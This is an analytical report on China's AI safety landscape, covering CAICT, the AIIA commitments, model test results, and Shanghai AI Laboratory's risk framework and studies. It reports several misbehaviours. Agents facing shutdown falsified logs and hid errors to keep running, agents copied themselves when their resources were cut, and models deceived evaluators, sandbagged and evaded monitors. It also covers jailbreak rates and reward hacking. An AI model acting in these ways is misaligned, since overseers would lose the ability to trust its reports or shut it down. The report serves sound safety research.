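CAICT recommended long-term monitoring of loss-of-control risks and technical preparation for them. It also made "frontier risks" a separate category, divided into models resisting alignment (efforts to make them follow human intentions) and models developing self-awareness. Its example of self-awareness was AI agents talking to each other in a non-human language, which is weak evidence for it.

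The ranking makes sense for an agency that has to decide what to regulate this year. Its weakness is that it relies heavily on likelihood, which nobody can reliably estimate for an event that has not yet happened. By CAICT's own method, the priority should rise as the technology matures. Ten months later, TC260's third framework listed deceiving evaluators and escaping from test environments among the reported behaviour of existing models. CAICT tied its ranking to artificial general intelligence, so it could argue that these cases belong in a different row. But they make the low likelihood harder to defend.

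The report omits chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. AI Safety in China called this surprising, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had spoken publicly about their importance.

Slides from CAICT's 2025 governance research list four authors, from CAICT, the AIIA, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. The slides draw on Chinese sources and foreign work, including the Stanford AI Index and a paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from the German research centre CISPA. They list lapses in value alignment among fast-growing "unknown risks".

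Some of the evidence on the slides is much thinner. One example is a February 2025 game in which DeepSeek persuaded ChatGPT that the rules had changed, made illegal moves and won. The authors called it Chinese chess, probably a mistake for ordinary chess, according to Ding's newsletter. A YouTube channel had covered the match. Another example is KawaiiGPT, a tool for criminals that appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub and took less than five minutes to install. The authors used it to show how open-source software makes misuse easier. Ding cited an analysis that found such tools helpful to unskilled hackers but technically underwhelming.

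### What AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 added

CAICT released a new version of its benchmark on 10 February 2026, eleven weeks after the 58-page report. The original had three dimensions: content safety, resistance to attacks and safety in applications. Version 2.0 added three more:

- frontier safety, which includes a model's self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields;
- safety in particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport;
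- safety of newer products, namely agents and the platforms that run them.

CAICT included loss of control in its test plan soon after ranking the risk fairly low. This is consistent with the report, which had recommended monitoring among other measures.

The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on a user's own device. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Failing to refuse is the more serious problem for an agent, because it can act on the request. Checking only the agents' answers would have missed this problem.

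AI Safety in China noted that the test categories for the first half of 2026 covered only part of version 2.0, and it was unclear when CAICT would test for the full set of frontier risks and publish the results. Until then, the new dimension mostly shows what CAICT intends to measure.

### The AIIA and the commitments of December 2024

Four state bodies led the creation of the AIIA in October 2017: the economic planning agency, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the CAC. It was meant to help carry out that year's national AI plan, though it calls itself market-driven. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, examined a membership list from March 2020 and found that 511 of the 567 named members were companies. However, state-owned enterprises and government members held nearly half of the vice-chair positions. The alliance also ran competitions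 through which the government gave money to promising companies. The winner of a 2018 medical AI contest, for example, received a prize, three years of research subsidies and an investment of 20 million yuan (about $3 million) from a state-backed fund.

Luong and Arnold concluded that the AIIA's activities probably reflect the central government's priorities, especially where these differ from what companies want. Their data predate the alliance's work on frontier models, but their conclusion still helps explain why Chinese companies would sign a voluntary document from the AIIA.

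On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed the alliance's AI Safety Commitments. AI Safety in China named eight of them: the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, the large technology companies Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. The signatories agreed to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's development, and made six promises:

1. to give resources to dedicated safety teams;
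2. to test models rigorously, for example by red-teaming;
3. to strengthen data security;
4. to improve the security of AI software and hardware;
5. to be more transparent and allow outside oversight;
6. to advance research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots.

CAICT asked the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were keeping these promises, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for evaluation. It wanted to compile good practice for the industry, and it also encouraged the companies to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. The reports went to CAICT, and the commitments include no binding penalty for a company that breaks them.

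By early 2025, three Chinese companies had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Those commitments place more emphasis on thresholds, levels of risk that a developer defines in advance as unacceptable. Outsiders can check whether a company has crossed a threshold it published more easily than they can check a claim to test rigorously, which almost any company can make.

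In early February 2026, shortly before OpenClaw became a national concern, 13 Chinese companies signed a further set of AIIA commitments on agent safety.

### Safety teams and published test results

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the chatbot Doubao, has reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, at the same rank as its model-building team Seed and its video app Douyin, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). Wang Yinglei, who used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, leads it. The reported change is relevant to the promise to have safety teams, although ByteDance is not among the eight signatories that AI Safety in China named.

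The department grew out of a global data team from 2023. It reportedly finds, generates and cleans training data, sets standards for it and judges its quality. This work can make a model safer, but none of it tests for dangerous capabilities. The department's high rank may give safety staff more influence over product teams, but it may equally be a data department with a new name.

Evidence on the promises of testing and transparency is much broader. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to the specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, according to *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* in The Indian Express. Only nine models had such a result by launch.

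SemiAnalysis counted a figure or a substantive finding on, for instance, harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities as disclosure. It did not count a general statement that a company had tested its model, or apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). A company that published results only for its largest model and released ten smaller versions would score one out of eleven, so the 3.6 per cent figure probably understates disclosure for the most important models. SemiAnalysis warned against using its figures to rank companies by safety.

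SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results across cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding is harder to attribute to the way it counted, though companies may have run such tests privately. Leading American companies have published safety reports for some of their major models, but SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, so the size of the difference is unknown.

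DeepSeek, a signatory, describes its safety work in a public document about its models and training. It says it conducts safety evaluations and attack tests, develops internal systems for managing risk, and uses specialised data to bring its models closer to human values. It also admits that it cannot fully prevent false answers. These statements do not include test results for any particular model.

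In October 2026, AI Safety in China covered DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing the task as intended.

In September 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a modified version of DeepSeek's R1 model. According to the developers' own figures, reported in etnet's *華為與浙大發布安全版DeepSeek模型* (2025), it blocked nearly 100 per cent of ordinary harmful requests in 14 categories, including politically sensitive content and incitement to crime. It blocked just over 40 per cent of jailbreak attempts, which used methods such as role play and coded messages. The developers combined these results into an overall score of 83 per cent, which obscures the model's weakness against jailbreaks. They also reported that the changes reduced the model's general performance by less than 1 per cent.

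A Chinese safety company, Fangcun AI, later assessed DeepSeek's version 4.1 and found it substantially safer than earlier DeepSeek models and close to leading closed models in several areas, but in some cases the model prioritized finishing its task over following its restrictions. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said in *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, that this was a common problem and not specific to DeepSeek. Fangcun did not build the model and describes its assessment as independent, but it has a commercial interest in demand for safety testing.

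### Foreign tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Foreign testers have concentrated on open-weight models, which they can download and examine without the developer's help. The safety non-profit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and it refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the American models in the comparison in capability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that Z.ai had signed the AIIA commitments but published no safety framework for this model.

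A model that never refuses can also help defenders. When escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM-5.2 because safeguards prevented American models from helping. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks people overstate this benefit, since attackers can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) after the model came into use but before the planned release of its weights. They found that K3 was well behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks but ahead of GLM-5.2. K3's safeguards did not block these tasks, according to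 The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI also compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models and found that the gap in cyber capability had narrowed during 2026. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but UK AISI made the measurements.

CAICT, a Western non-profit and two governments all found that Chinese models too readily help with cyberattacks. Because they have different interests and used different tests, their agreement is stronger evidence than any one of their percentages. There is no such agreement on biological risks, where only SaferAI's result is relevant, or on loss of control. Within China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have done more on those two subjects than CAICT has published.

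### Two releases that developers changed for safety reasons

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights. The company said the model's ability to find security flaws had grown faster than expected, and that it needed about two weeks to complete safety assessments and strengthen safeguards. In the meantime, it gave access to a small group of launch partners. In The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

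Z.ai added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and it trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It planned to offer the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users. The model's weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026).

After that date, the controls depended largely on the goodwill of users. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company's one remaining control is the licence. Certain businesses that offer the model as a service must pass a Z.ai security review if their revenue exceeds a set amount, IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reported. This may restrain a large cloud provider, but probably not a criminal who runs the model privately.

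In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests finding and confirming software flaws, against 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. It was well behind on ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into working attacks, with 54.4 per cent against 78.0. Z.ai had measured GLM-5.2 at only 24.4 per cent on ExploitBench, and the increase worried the company.

Anthropic then ran its own test of GLM-5.3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in 410 attempts on ExploitBench, the model produced 50 complete attacks, compared with 56 for Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic also judged the model's safeguards weak. The test came from outside Z.ai, but Anthropic is a competitor that keeps its own weights private and argues that open weights are dangerous. Both companies had a reason to report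 high capability, because Z.ai wants customers to believe its model is powerful and Anthropic wants governments to worry that it is. A test by a body with neither interest would be more convincing.

In October 2026, Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing cyber-related material from the training data and from the environments in which the model learned by trial and error, while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would push cyber capability beyond what any model could already do. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

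This method suits open weights better than safeguards that block requests do, because removing the refusals does not give a model knowledge it never learned. Someone with enough data and computing power could still teach the model that knowledge. The reduction was also modest, since K3.1 Pro remained better at these tasks than its predecessor, which the British and American institutes had already found willing to help with attacks. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November, which would let outsiders check its figures.

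## Shanghai AI Laboratory and the technical research groups

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, builds AI models and tests other developers' models for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 it published test results on biological and chemical risks, subjects that CAICT left out of its long safety report that November. Much of the other technical safety research in China comes from university groups in Beijing and Shanghai, which publish on agents, open-weight models and the misuse of AI in biology.

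### Who publishes, and what they found

The table lists a recent paper from each of six institutions. Five come from research round-ups in Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), listed for the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, proposed a framework for evaluating and governing frontier risks. The people in the second column are prominent in safety research at each institution but did not necessarily write the paper next to their names.

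| Institution | People or teams | Recent paper | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Zhou Bowen (director), Jing Shao, Xia Hu | *AgentDoG* (2026) | Monitoring what agents do |
| Peking University | Yang Yaodong | *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs* (2025), with Tsinghua | Erasing dangerous knowledge from a model |
| Tsinghua University | Huang Minlie | *SafeSearch* (2025), with 01.AI and Nanyang Technological University | Automated red-teaming of search agents |
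| Fudan University | Yang Min | *AutoControl Arena* (2026) | Building test environments automatically |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | AI Security Lab, GAIR | *SafeProtein* (2025), with Peking University and others | Misuse of models that design proteins |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Zeng Yi | *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) | Tests for frontier risks |

The newsletter's 2026 round-up was mainly about agents. Yang Min's team at Fudan designed a system to produce reliable agent tests quickly. Files, databases and tool outputs run as real program code, so they stay consistent, while a language model writes the dialogue. The team found that weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised misaligned actions as legitimate behaviour, which is harder for a supervisor to notice.

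Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave agents tasks that they could complete only by doing something malicious. AI Safety in China reported that eight of the ten frontier models misbehaved in more than 65 per cent of cases. Some agents that expected a shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. Better reasoning changed the misbehaviour from deception to open rule-breaking that the model justified to itself, but did not reduce it. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers removed every honest route to success. Agents could still have given up on the task, but most did not.

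Other groups work on making open-weight models harder to abuse. Researchers at South China University of Technology trained models to answer harmful questions with something harmless and irrelevant, such as how to make coffee when the user asks about a bomb. If an attacker later retrains such a model to comply, the model loses its general ability to follow instructions. The Peking and Tsinghua team tried to erase dangerous knowledge altogether and claims that retraining cannot restore it.

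That claim needs testing by people who want to break the method. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from Concordia AI and Z.ai, that attackers have defeated leading erasure methods by retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Even after successful erasure, a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

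In biology, the *SafeProtein* team tested models that generate protein sequences and structures. It used 429 toxins and viral proteins confirmed by laboratory experiments, and its attacks got past the models' safeguards up to 70 per cent of the time. Safeguards that fail this often offer little protection, although producing a harmful sequence is only one step towards a weapon. Another team, at Zhejiang University, linked harmful and safe proteins in a large database and used it to steer protein-generating models towards safe proteins.

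Zeng Yi's institute is hard to separate from his other work. He lists five affiliations on *ForesightSafety Bench*, including a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an organisation called Long-term AI. He also co-leads an AI safety programme for a committee of the World Internet Conference (WIC). In March 2026, WIC (2026) reported that he had presented the outline of a report on frontier risks to committee members and more than 50 experts. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), apparently that report, came out in November and includes an assessment of how ready governance systems are for frontier AI.

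The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, has no paper in either round-up. The newsletter presents both as small selections, so the academy's absence is only weak evidence of how much safety work it does.

### What the paper counts measure

Concordia AI keeps a database of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it counted nearly 15 papers a month over the six months before May 2024, up from 6 a month over the previous seven months. Its later counts were about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. The database held more than 700 papers from April 2023 to November 2025.

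To enter the database, a paper or preprint needs a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. It must also deal with frontier models, meaning mainly large general-purpose models or models for scientific research. Concordia AI then sorts the papers by subject:

- alignment, or making a model's actions match what people want;
- robustness against attacks and other outside disturbance;
- systemic safety, which includes cyberattacks, scientific misuse and watermarking;
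- monitoring, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and interpretability, the study of how models work inside.

In 2024, alignment was the most popular subject. Interpretability was relatively rare, partly because much of that research uses smaller models, which the selection rule excludes. The rule may also exaggerate growth, since a researcher who studied attacks on small models in 2022 and repeats the work on a large one in 2026 enters the count without having changed subject.

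The counts also don't compare safety papers with all Chinese research on large models, which has probably grown quickly, so the safety share could be rising, flat or falling. Readers can't tell from the counts whether any company uses the methods. The counts also give a minor variation on a known jailbreak the same weight as a new way to test for self-replication, and they leave out companies' unpublished tests.

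Concordia AI used the same database to identify key research groups. It looked at each paper's last two or three authors, who usually guide the research, and chose groups where one such author had at least three frontier safety papers. Eleven groups qualified in 2024, mostly at universities. The previous list had 13, but Concordia AI had since tightened its criteria, so the drop does not mean that the field shrank.

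Eight of the 11 groups had a senior researcher who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or who ranked among the top 2 per cent of scientists in the field by citations. Concordia AI inferred that their safety research was likely to be good, but acknowledged that these measures are incomplete and lag behind current work. The inference is fairly weak, since a researcher can earn either honour for work unrelated to safety. The label "Chinese" is also loose, since one of the groups is at Microsoft Research Asia, part of an American company, and the ByteDance researchers who did the relevant work were in the United States.

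### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers of advanced models. It is separate from TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 1.0 dates from 2025 and version 2.0 from July 2026.

The project's website, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, groups risks by where the threat comes from:

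- misuse, where someone outside deliberately uses a model to cause harm;
- loss of control, where the model itself tends to undermine human control;
- accidents, where an operator makes a mistake or the model misjudges a situation, for example in critical infrastructure;
- systemic risks, where widely used AI no longer fits existing social, economic and legal institutions.

Loss of control can be active, where an AI system works against human control, or passive, where people gradually give up oversight. The passive form can occur without any system resisting control. Most of the laboratory's published tests are for signs of the active form, probably because researchers cannot observe slow changes in institutions by questioning a model.

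A developer who follows the framework goes through six stages:

1. Risk identification: list the ways in which the model could cause serious harm.
2. Risk thresholds: decide in advance what would be unacceptable and what would be an early warning.
3. Risk analysis: test the model during development and before release, and keep watching it afterwards.
4. Risk evaluation: place the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
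5. Risk mitigation: add safeguards and test again until the remaining risk is acceptable.
6. Risk governance: set up risk committees, review boards and clear lines of responsibility.

### Yellow lines, red lines and what they trigger

The framework defines a red line as an unacceptable outcome and a yellow line as an early warning that a model could contribute to one. Version 2.0 specifies red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

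A developer works out where the lines are by considering the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability together. For self-replication, the developer would ask whether the model runs somewhere with access to other machines, whether the model or a user has a reason to make copies, and whether the model can install a working copy. A model that can do this might pose little risk on an isolated computer but much more with access to a company's cloud account.

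*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025), the companion study to version 1.0 of the framework, sets out what each zone requires. Tse and colleagues later adapted the zones for open-weight models.

| Zone | General rule | If the developer plans to publish the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release with documentation, provided that modified versions would also be safe enough |
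| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Staged release, access for vetted users, or online access while the developer assesses a release of the weights |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is low enough | Suspend or postpone release |

Developers have to decide whether a model is unsafe before any red-line outcome happens, so they must infer from tests whether the model makes that outcome realistic. This leaves a lot of room for judgement, and two developers who agree on the red line could still put the same model in different zones. The framework is also voluntary, so a company that puts its own model in the red zone has no legal duty under it to stop.

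Open weights cause a more practical problem. In version 2.0, the main safeguards for the yellow zone are checks on users' identities, filters on an online service's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where the model runs. These all depend on the developer controlling access to the model, and the developer loses that control once anyone can download the weights.

Tse and colleagues propose judging an open-weight model by the worst version that a capable attacker could make from it. They say testers should retrain the model for harmful purposes and measure what it can then do. An open-weight model would therefore cross a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They add a fourth consideration, societal resilience, because the same model may be tolerable in a country with strong cyber defences and too dangerous in one without them. This is reasonable in theory but hard to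 apply to open-weight models, since people in every country can download them on the same day.

The document leaves loss-of-control risks out of its list of dangers because the authors see no substantial evidence that open release makes them worse. But they also warn that flaws in a widely used open model, including an ability to trick monitoring systems, spread to products that the developer cannot repair. A model's ability to evade monitoring seems relevant to loss of control, so the exclusion is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document.

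Z.ai contributed to the guide although it had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. The guide cites the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example to follow, so Z.ai is partly recommending its own conduct. The recommendations are for developers in general, and the guide includes no promise by Z.ai to apply them to its next model.

### Which lines the models crossed in 2025

For the first companion study, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the other ten came from Meta, Mistral AI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. None of the 18 crossed a red line.

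| Risk area | What the laboratory tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber offence | Hacking exercises and autonomous attacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge, refusals, and fixing errors in biology experiments | The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in dialogue | Most models in the yellow zone |
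| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure and deliberately underperforming in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing aligned while secretly pursuing another goal | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Installing a working copy on other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
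| Collusion | Groups of agents committing fraud | No zone |

The laboratory did not assign collusion a risk zone because it considers collusion a systemic risk, which testers cannot judge from one model's abilities. It was also cautious about biology, saying that a firmer verdict would need detailed threat modelling. These limits are sensible, but they leave the study without a firm answer on biology, where a mistake could be most deadly.

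The green result for AI research and development is based only on a test for hidden goals. A model without hidden goals could still greatly speed up AI research, so the result does not show that the models were too weak to help build their successors.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually fell in newer models. This trend is more worrying than the zones. Reasoning models also accounted for the yellow results in deception and self-replication. At least in this group, more capable models were not reliably safer.

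### Self-replication, from scenario to result

The laboratory defines self-replication as an AI system copying its weights, application code and operating environment to another machine and running a complete working copy without human supervision. This is dangerous because copies could keep running elsewhere after people switch off the original.

In a separate 2025 paper, *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Shanghai AI Laboratory asked whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. It designed two situations that might give an agent a reason to do so. In one, demand on a computer system suddenly rose, and the agent could copy itself to help manage the load. In the other, the agent faced a cut in the resources it needed to run.

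The researchers then followed each agent through four stages, which AI Safety in China described:

1. The agent recognises that its situation calls for action.
2. It forms an intention to replicate.
3. It successfully creates a copy.
4. It checks that copying has achieved what it wanted.

Separating the stages is useful because the remedies differ. If an agent tries to copy itself and fails, the problem is its motivation, which will become more dangerous as its skills improve. An agent that can copy itself but never does so unprompted is mainly a misuse risk, because a person could still tell it to.

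More than half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. This seems to conflict with the companion study, which put most of its models in the green zone for the same risk, but the two studies used different models, and a tendency in a staged situation is weaker evidence of danger than a full assessment of environment, motive and ability. The resource-cut scenario is probably more telling than the demand-surge one, because a model that copies itself in response to a cut in its own resources is much closer to what people fear. Starting extra copies during a surge in demand is normal engineering practice, and the problem there is mainly that nobody gave permission.

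The laboratory made its tests harder in the next edition, in which the agent works under repeated threats of termination.

### The 2026 edition and the cyber results

Version 1.5 of the companion study, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 newer models. Eight were Chinese, including Kimi K2, GLM-4.7 and ByteDance's Doubao, and the others included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The team updated five of the seven risk areas, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical risks. The overview table in the 2025 edition gave a zone for nearly every test, but the one in version 1.5 gives none, which makes it harder to see whether the newer models had moved closer to a red line.

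The team tested separately whether a model could help a human carry out a cyberattack and whether it could carry out a whole attack itself. It tested the first with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. The model worked as an agent in a sealed environment with standard hacking tools. For autonomous attacks, the team added 17 complex scenarios to a benchmark called PACEbench, which now has 32 test environments.

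Models with better general reasoning did better at the exercises. They quickly solved easy and medium tasks but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They also tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they rarely corrected a failed approach.

These limits may already be out of date. The team tested only models available by 31 January 2026, and the newest Z.ai model it tested was GLM-4.7. By August, Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability.

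Version 1.5 has stronger evidence on how training and experience can make a model less safe. Liu and colleagues found that a model could become dishonest across unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5 per cent of its training data was flawed. Reducing that share improved honesty slightly. A company that trains on large amounts of user feedback or text from other models would struggle to keep the share of flawed data that low.

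The team also studied what it calls misevolution, in which an agent becomes less safe as it adds to its own memory and tools. An agent may learn that an unsafe shortcut worked before, or make a faulty tool and reuse it. Written safety reminders gave only superficial protection. Misevolution matters for products like OpenClaw because testing before release cannot cover habits an agent picks up months later. The team was less worried about OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where contact with other agents did not seem to make them less safe.

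In the 2026 edition, the team also tested remedies. One training method made models harder to manipulate, reducing the shift in their opinions by up to 62.36 per cent with no loss of general ability. The test used models to persuade other models, so the result is only weak evidence of how well people would resist the same arguments. For cyber defence, the team had attacking and defending AI systems compete repeatedly and reported that this improved the repair of software flaws.

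### A laboratory that builds, tests and sets standards

Shanghai AI Laboratory says its safety work follows the "AI-45° Law", its principle for balancing safety and capability. The name refers to the line on a graph along which safety and capability rise at the same rate. In July 2025, the laboratory applied the idea to its own model, SafeWork-R1. It has also released software for testing and diagnosing other models, and AgentDoG, a set of small models that monitor agents for unsafe behaviour.

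Building models makes the laboratory better at studying them. The work on flawed training data required training models and changing their data, which researchers with access only to a finished chatbot could not have done. Laboratories with this experience can also turn a finding into a tool, as the Shanghai laboratory did with AgentDoG. The system is designed to identify where a risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow, which is more useful to an engineer than a simple warning.

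Neither edition of the companion study includes a model made by the laboratory. The laboratory's SafeWork-R1 came out two weeks after the first edition's cut-off, which explains its absence there, but it had been out for six months by the second cut-off. Readers can see how Shanghai AI Laboratory rates models from Alibaba and OpenAI, but they have no comparable result for its own. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are usually open to the opposite criticism, that they mostly evaluate their own models.

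A similar problem affects AgentDoG, which the laboratory says beats GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro at explaining why an agent went wrong. The laboratory also created ATBench, a test of 500 human-checked agent interactions, so it built both a safety product and a way to measure such products. But it released the models and the test openly, which lets others repeat the comparison.

Zhou Bowen directs the laboratory, is an author of version 1.5 and chairs the standards group WG9. These roles give tests for deception and self-replication a better chance of reaching a national standard, but they could also favour the laboratory's methods over those of its competitors. Independent checks are therefore more important, and the simplest is for an outside team to test the laboratory's own models against the thresholds it set for other developers.

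## University policy institutes and legal scholars

Chinese scholars of public policy, international relations and law also work on AI governance. Those at policy institutes mostly write about diplomacy and international rules. Law professors have drafted complete AI laws for China, but the government had not published an official draft by late 2026.

### Three policy institutes

Two of the best-known institutes are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Institute for AI International Governance studies how countries could make rules for AI together. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar, heads it, and Xiao Qian is his deputy. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) treats AI as a matter of foreign policy and military risk, and does much of its AI work through unofficial dialogues. Its founder, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister. In a 2020 essay with John Allen, a retired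 American general, she argued that China and the United States should discuss limits on AI-enabled weapons despite their rivalry. Sun Chenghao studies relations with the United States at CISS.

*全球人工智能治理与中国方案* (Global AI Governance and China's Approach) is a draft for comment that Xue's institute wrote with the technology company Alibaba. It is undated but probably from 2024, because it refers to just over a year of work on governing generative AI. It says that large language models might mark the transition from narrow to general AI and could change the balance of power between countries. It argues that Chinese officials, companies and academics already share a basic approach to governing these models, and that this approach should keep changing as the technology develops. Alibaba builds such models and benefits from flexible rules, so the paper is better evidence of what industry and academia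 could agree on than of independent academic opinion.

Yao Xu is secretary general of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), the centre's report for a forum at the July 2026 World AI Conference, puts more weight on access to AI than on dangerous capabilities. Yao calls security a bottom line but argues that governments must also make AI affordable and useful in more countries. Otherwise, developing countries may keep supplying data and buying products under rules that others write. Yao's team wants rich countries to do more than sell equipment and run short courses. They should also help developing countries build their own computing infrastructure, train staff, develop models for less common languages and evaluate safety.

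Much of this work is close to government policy. Yao's team starts from the government's Global AI Governance Action Plan and presents Chinese open models as an international public good. It says Western governments have reduced their emphasis on AI safety, citing the new names of the British and American AI safety institutes. The team also presents a Malaysian company that runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek models as an example of sovereign AI, but this weakens its argument because Malaysia still depends on a foreign supplier for the chips.

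The centre's shorter pieces can be more candid. Ten days after the May 2026 summit between Xi and Trump, the centre published an English commentary, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). It reported that private AI investment in the United States was about 23 times China's and that the gap was still widening. It called advanced chips the most easily verified test of both governments' sincerity about an AI dialogue.

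### Who drafted the model laws

At least four groups of legal scholars have each published a draft AI law. A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, released its first version in August 2023. Zhou Hui, deputy director of the academy's office for cyber and information law, leads the work. The latest version, from June 2025, has 30 authors, including Hong Yanqing, the professor who welcomed the discussion of extreme risks in TC260's second framework.

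Another draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, followed in March 2024. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) in Beijing and Yang, from a law university in Xi'an, wrote it with a wider group of experts. Nanjing University scholars led by Chen Kun released an "AI Basic Law" in April 2026, and Zhejiang University published its own draft that October.

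| | CASS-led Model Law | CUPL-led draft | Nanjing Basic Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form | Comprehensive law | Comprehensive law | Short statement of principles, with details left to later rules |
| Higher-risk AI | Permits for activities on a "negative list" | Special regime for "critical AI" | Prohibited uses and high-risk activities |
| Responsibility | Duties for developers and providers, with a "safe harbour" for generative AI | Liability for developers, providers or users, depending on the situation | Separate duties for developers, providers, deployers and users |

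The Zhejiang draft responds to complaints from companies. Scholars told Caixin that it includes specific provisions to protect users' rights and also addresses duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms.

### Permits, "critical AI" and prohibited uses

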